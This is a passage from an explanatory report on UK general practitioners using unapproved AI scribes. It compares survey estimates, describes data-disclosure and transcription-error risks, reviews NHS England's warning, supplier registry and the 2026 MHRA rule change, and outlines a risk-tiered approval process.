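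Three surveys of British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) show how much the answer depends on whom researchers ask. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, written with the Royal College of General Practitioners, covers any AI tool in clinical practice. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) and *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) cover only AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes.

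| | Nuffield Trust | Blease and colleagues | Derksen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPs surveyed | 2,108 | 1,003 | 598 |
| How they were found | The Royal College's annual survey | An online network for doctors | A market research company, which paid £20 each |
| Date | Published in 2025 | August 2025 | September–October 2025 |
| Question | Any AI tool | AI scribes | AI scribes |
| Current users | 28% | 14% | 40% |

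The last two surveys took place within two months of each other, and chance cannot explain the gap of 26 percentage points. Derksen's sample was unusually young and male, but weighting it to match the sex and job roles of English GPs raised the estimate to 43%. Doctors who use scribes may have been keener to answer questions about them. The Nuffield survey supports the lower estimate, since 57% of its AI users used AI for notes and documentation, or about 16% of all the GPs who responded.

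None of the three surveys included a direct question about approval. Nuffield's came closest, finding that 11% of GPs used only AI tools they had obtained themselves and another 4% used both their own tools and ones from their practice. Together, they make up 15% of all GPs and more than half of those using AI. These figures are only a rough measure of unapproved use, because a practice can later approve a tool that a doctor brought in, and a tool that a practice supplies can fail to meet national standards.

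Polls by vendors vary even more. Heidi, which makes the most popular scribe in both GP surveys, commissioned a poll in which nine in ten of 1,000 NHS professionals said they used AI in their work (Lagonsin, 2026). That poll covered every kind of AI and many kinds of staff. In the United States, a survey by Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells software to hospitals, found that 40% of health workers had come across unapproved AI at work and nearly 20% had used it. The 40% figure is a poor guide to how many people break the rules, since many colleagues can notice the same user.

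### What harm it does

The best-documented harm is the disclosure of confidential data. Verizon found that source code was the type of data employees most often submitted to outside AI services. Shadow AI was also the third most common careless or accidental insider action Verizon detected, with a share four times as high as the year before. *Top 5 Data-Layer Takeaways in the Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), a brief from the data security company Kiteworks, reports 858,440 data-loss events involving AI tools. These events show that information was heading to places the employer did not control, but they do not show that anyone misused it.

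IBM's annual study of data breach costs covered 602 breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) lists shadow AI among the causes of record average costs. But a company that cannot control its staff's AI tools may also have other security weaknesses that make a breach more expensive.

In medicine, a second risk is that an AI scribe gets the record wrong. In Blease's survey, 32% of the 141 users found errors often or always, and 14% judged the errors significant to critical. Only 57% corrected them often or almost always. In August 2026 Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*).

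Approval reduces the risk of disclosure more than the risk of error. An employer that signs a contract with a supplier can control where the data goes, so moving staff from personal accounts to an approved tool should cut disclosure sharply. An approved AI scribe can still mistranscribe a drug name. Training, checking and reporting reduce such errors, so a quick approval without these measures would help little.

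### Why staff go around approval

A faster route could remove some of the reasons. In 2025, each GP practice that wanted to follow the rules needed a trained clinical safety officer to oversee the tool. SSLMCs, which represents GPs locally, called it unrealistic for every practice to appoint one. It also warned that many integrated care boards, which plan local NHS services, could not yet give consistent advice. GPs in Nuffield's focus groups said some boards forbade all AI.

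Compliant products were also hard to get. In *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), Essex LMC, another local GP committee, blames NHS digital teams for delays in approving the links between scribes and GPs' record systems. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review of the products on sale in November 2025, reports that clinicians had little help checking suppliers' claims about regulation and data protection. Central staff who checked each product once and shared the results could solve much of this without accepting weaker evidence.

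Faster approval would not remove other reasons for using unapproved AI. Of the current users in Derksen's survey, who could give several reasons, 63% had picked their scribe because a colleague recommended it, 26% because their practice had commissioned it, and 13% because their local health board had. A doctor who prefers a colleague's choice may keep using it after the practice approves something else. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026) reports that staff in the American survey mainly used unapproved tools to work faster. An approved tool would satisfy them only if it were about as quick.

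Doctors who use their own tools seem to do so despite worrying about the risks. In Nuffield's survey, 80% of them worried about professional liability, the same share as among GPs using tools chosen by their practice. Others may see a scribe as too ordinary to need approval. One GP told Blease's team that they did not ask patients for consent "because it is just a scribing tool", and compared it to dictating a letter. A doctor who thinks this way may see no need to ask the practice either.

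Managers may also tolerate unapproved tools or use them themselves. GP partners, who jointly run their practices, made up 54% of the scribe users in Blease's survey but only 41% of the non-users, so the people who should enforce a practice's policy may be breaking it. Managers can also discourage use. Among Derksen's 136 past users, the most common reason for stopping, given by 32%, was a lack of support from the practice.

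### The 2025 warning

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, published guidance in April 2025 that encouraged the use of AI scribes. On 9 June its chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, sent a much sterner notice. He warned that non-compliant products were still in wide clinical use and that many suppliers approaching the NHS had not met basic standards, according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. Practices had to stop using non-compliant tools. Any product that summarised a consultation had to be registered with the MHRA as a Class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk class, for which manufacturers mostly certify themselves. Practices also had to complete their own assessments of clinical safety and data protection.

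Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects* (2025) reports that the notice made the local NHS trust, the practice or the individual clinician liable for a non-compliant tool. This is a real threat to a doctor, but it takes effect only if something goes wrong and a patient complains.

Derksen's survey, conducted three to four months later, found scribes in wide use. Only 12 of the 136 past users (9%) gave an official request to stop as a reason. This probably understates the warning's effect. Past users had stopped an average of 6.6 months before the survey, so many had stopped before the notice went out. Another 28% cited legal and liability issues, which the notice had stressed. The warning did reach some doctors, one of whom told Blease's team that losing the tool would probably force them to leave the NHS.

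### The supplier registry

Price-Forbes called the registry that followed a "tactical response" to the NHS's use of the technology, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*. It opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers. NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) sets out what a supplier had to submit:

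- registration as a Class 1 device, with evidence of how the company monitors safety after sale
- a completed assessment against NHS standards for digital products, with the certificates to support it
- evidence of benefit in the NHS, which could be a case study
- an account of the model's accuracy, its limits and any bias
- a video of up to three minutes for each function
- a signed declaration of what the product can do

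A procurement team checks within two weeks that the application is complete and gives feedback on the videos. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* calls these "preliminary completion checks" and says that NHS England does not endorse any of the suppliers. A hospital or practice must still assess the product itself, train its staff, and audit the notes after deployment using data it collects independently of the supplier. Trials can last up to four months and must meet the same standards.

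The registry is therefore meant to speed up approval by saving each buyer the work of collecting the same documents. It does not replace the local review, but a busy manager may treat a listing as approval, and official publicity encourages this. NHS England's launch announcement, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), presents the tools as NHS-backed. Even the Royal College of Physicians, in a critical statement, calls the registry "NHS-approved". If local reviewers check less carefully because they think someone else has checked, the supplier's own declaration becomes the main safeguard.

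The route also leaves out many of the people it might have drawn in, because the guidance is for organisations and explicitly excludes individuals who want to use a tool outside their employer's supervision. A GP with a personal account cannot apply to the registry and has to persuade the practice to adopt a product and do the paperwork. NHS North East London ICB has made this step easier by supporting the safety process for all its practices together, according to its *AI Scribes for Primary Care*. Each practice informs its patients, updates its privacy notice, and notifies the data protection officer, who then has a record of who uses scribes.

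### The change to the rules in July 2026

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), which narrowed the requirement that had made many scribes non-compliant. A covering letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), explains that some products intended only to transcribe and summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Products intended to support diagnosis or treatment, or to carry out clinical actions automatically, are still medical devices.

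In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that a scribe does more than transcribe, because it selects what is important enough to go into the summary. The college also warns that two similar products could face different rules depending on how their makers describe them. Derksen's survey gives this objection some support. Of the 216 current users who described what they did with their scribe, 20 (9%) mentioned help with clinical decisions, such as suggesting possible diagnoses, and eight mentioned prescribing. So a product sold only for taking notes can take on a medical role without any change in its official purpose.

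The change also makes unapproved use harder to track. A scribe that was non-compliant in June 2025 because it lacked device registration may now comply unchanged, so a survey that found fewer non-compliant tools after July 2026 would not show that doctors had become more careful.

### Whether the registry reduced unapproved use

Suppliers responded quickly, and NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 of them by 8 October 2026. Robinson (2026) reports in *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* that NHS England's Midlands region chose Heidi as its only supplier in July. Heidi was also the scribe that 86% of the users in Blease's study already had, so many doctors would not need to change products to comply, and their practices would only need to complete the assessments.

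These figures don't show how many practices have done so. When asked which of its GP practices used scribes, NHS Nottingham and Nottinghamshire ICB (2026) said in July that it did not hold the information. On the break-even test, the registry has clearly attracted suppliers, but its effect on the doctors using their products is unknown. A board that keeps a record, as North East London does, could at least count the practices that come forward.

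NHS England promotes the results of a trial of one scribe at nine sites in London, which covered more than 17,000 patient encounters. Clinicians spent 23.5% more of their appointments interacting directly with patients, appointments were 8.2% shorter, and emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift. These results are reasons to offer staff a good tool, which might persuade people who now use their own to switch, but the trial did not measure whether anyone stopped using an unapproved scribe.

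The two scribe surveys cannot fill that gap either, because both came after the warning and before the registry, and respondents answered each one only once. They could serve as a baseline if the same researchers repeated them with the same recruitment method, since results differ more between methods than the registry could plausibly change them. A hospital group could get a firmer answer by introducing an approved tool at some sites several months before others and comparing the share of staff who use AI through personal accounts, which Verizon measures among AI users. If that share fell only at the sites with the new tool, the tool would be the likely cause. If total AI use rose and the share using personal accounts stayed the same, the tool would mostly have added users.

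### How a risk-tiered review works

An organisation can speed up approval for simple uses without weakening it for dangerous ones by sorting requests according to risk. The MHRA's distinction between taking notes and supporting diagnosis offers a natural dividing line. A hospital could apply it to scribes as follows:

1. **Request.** A doctor states what the tool will do, what patient data it will handle and who will check its output.
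2. **Pre-cleared uses.** If the doctor wants a scribe that the hospital has already assessed, only to draft notes for the doctor to check, the doctor can start after a short training session.
3. **Full review.** If the tool will suggest a diagnosis, order a test or change a prescription, the request goes to the clinical safety committee, and the doctor waits for its decision.
4. **Checks afterwards.** Each month a reviewer takes a random sample of notes and usage logs. The reviewer looks for errors that the doctor missed and for uses outside the pre-cleared category. Any such use stops until the committee has reviewed it.

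Suppose the committee receives 30 requests a month and can review ten. The backlog grows by 20 a month and reaches 240 after a year, and doctors tired of waiting start using their own AI accounts. If 24 of the 30 requests are for pre-cleared note-taking, only six need full review, and the committee has time left to check the logs. It reviews the dangerous requests as thoroughly as before, and sooner.

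The monthly checks are essential because people classify their own requests and have a reason to describe them as low-risk. A small sample can catch common misuse. If 9% of users were asking a note-taking tool for help with decisions, as in Derksen's survey, checking the logs of 30 random users would find at least one of them about 94% of the time. Detecting rare but serious mistakes would take a much larger sample, which is also why Utah could learn little about them from 250 renewals.

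Checking notes against what was said also requires a recording or transcript. NHS standards call for suppliers to delete patient session data automatically unless the law requires them to keep it, so the hospital has to draw its sample before the deletion date or get a lawful basis for keeping a few recordings longer. Otherwise, the reviewer can't check whether a note is correct, only whether it looks plausible.

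Updates can move a tool from one tier to another. A scribe that gains a feature for ordering tests no longer belongs in the pre-cleared group, even if the doctor never asked for the feature. NHS England tells organisations to review such changes and secure contractual rights to check the product when the supplier updates its AI model. A hospital could also keep new features switched off until someone has assessed them.

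Logs from the approved tool don't record what staff do in other tools, so the hospital also needs to monitor its network for personal AI accounts and decide how to respond to staff who keep using them. It could begin with a reminder and an offer of the approved tool, then block access for those who persist. Otherwise the fast route may attract mainly staff who would have followed the rules anyway, while the others ignore it, as most stem cell clinics ignored the FDA's offer.
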